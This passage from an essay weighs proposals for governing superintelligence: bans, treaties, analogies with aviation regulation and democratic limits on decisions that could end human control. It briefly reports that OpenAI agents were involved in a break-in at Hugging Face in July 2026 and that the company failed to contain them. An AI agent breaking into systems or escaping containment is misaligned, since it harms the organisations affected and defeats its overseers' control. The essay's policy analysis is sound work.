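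O'Sullivan's case is much stronger against claims that superintelligence is inevitable than against claims that it is dangerous. If it is certain to arrive, the only choice left is who builds it, and the companies are the obvious candidates. But governments can forbid a dangerous technology if it is avoidable. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, and the British MPs who want a ban all warn of extinction to take the decision away from the companies.

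A columnist for ITWeb, a South African technology publication, points out that saying an AI agent "went rogue" can obscure that people gave it access, permissions and too little supervision. This applies to the break-in at Hugging Face, for which OpenAI was responsible whatever its agents were doing. Someone can accept this and still fear more capable systems, since a company that failed to contain its agents in July 2026 may find their successors harder to contain.

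O'Sullivan's remedies also overlap with those of the people he criticizes. He suggests that companies show a system is safe before releasing it, that citizens' assemblies get real authority over local uses of AI, and that international agreements limit the most dangerous research. Many campaigners against superintelligence would support most of these proposals.

#### Binding international limits

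Other outsiders want governments to forbid superintelligence by treaty. This is the only proposal that would restrain American and Chinese companies alike, so it best answers the objection about China. It also requires the most cooperation, and each government would have to believe it could catch the other cheating.

Supporters of global rules often compare AI with aviation, as Gates does. Finlay, who runs the nonprofit Partnership on AI, points out that governments created a UN aviation agency in 1944 and that accident rates then fell dramatically. But aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from crashes, and nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. A government may also expect a military advantage from building superintelligence first, which gives it a reason to take risks that airlines don't have.

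A treaty between governments wouldn't give ordinary people a vote, so it falls well short of the all-affected principle. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, defends settling for less at first because mass voting came late in the history of most democracies. Earlier steps limited the ruler's arbitrary power and made the ruler answerable to others. For AI, the equivalent might be compulsory audits, incident reports and a regulator that can refuse permission. A country could introduce these long before anyone works out how to hold a world vote.

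Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that even an ideal democracy, in which everyone could vote, should face limits on what it may decide. A plausible example is a decision that would stop later generations from governing themselves. On that view, if building superintelligence carried a serious risk of permanently ending human control, no majority could approve it on behalf of people who haven't been born. Whether the risk is that serious is a question of fact, and AI companies hold much of the evidence.
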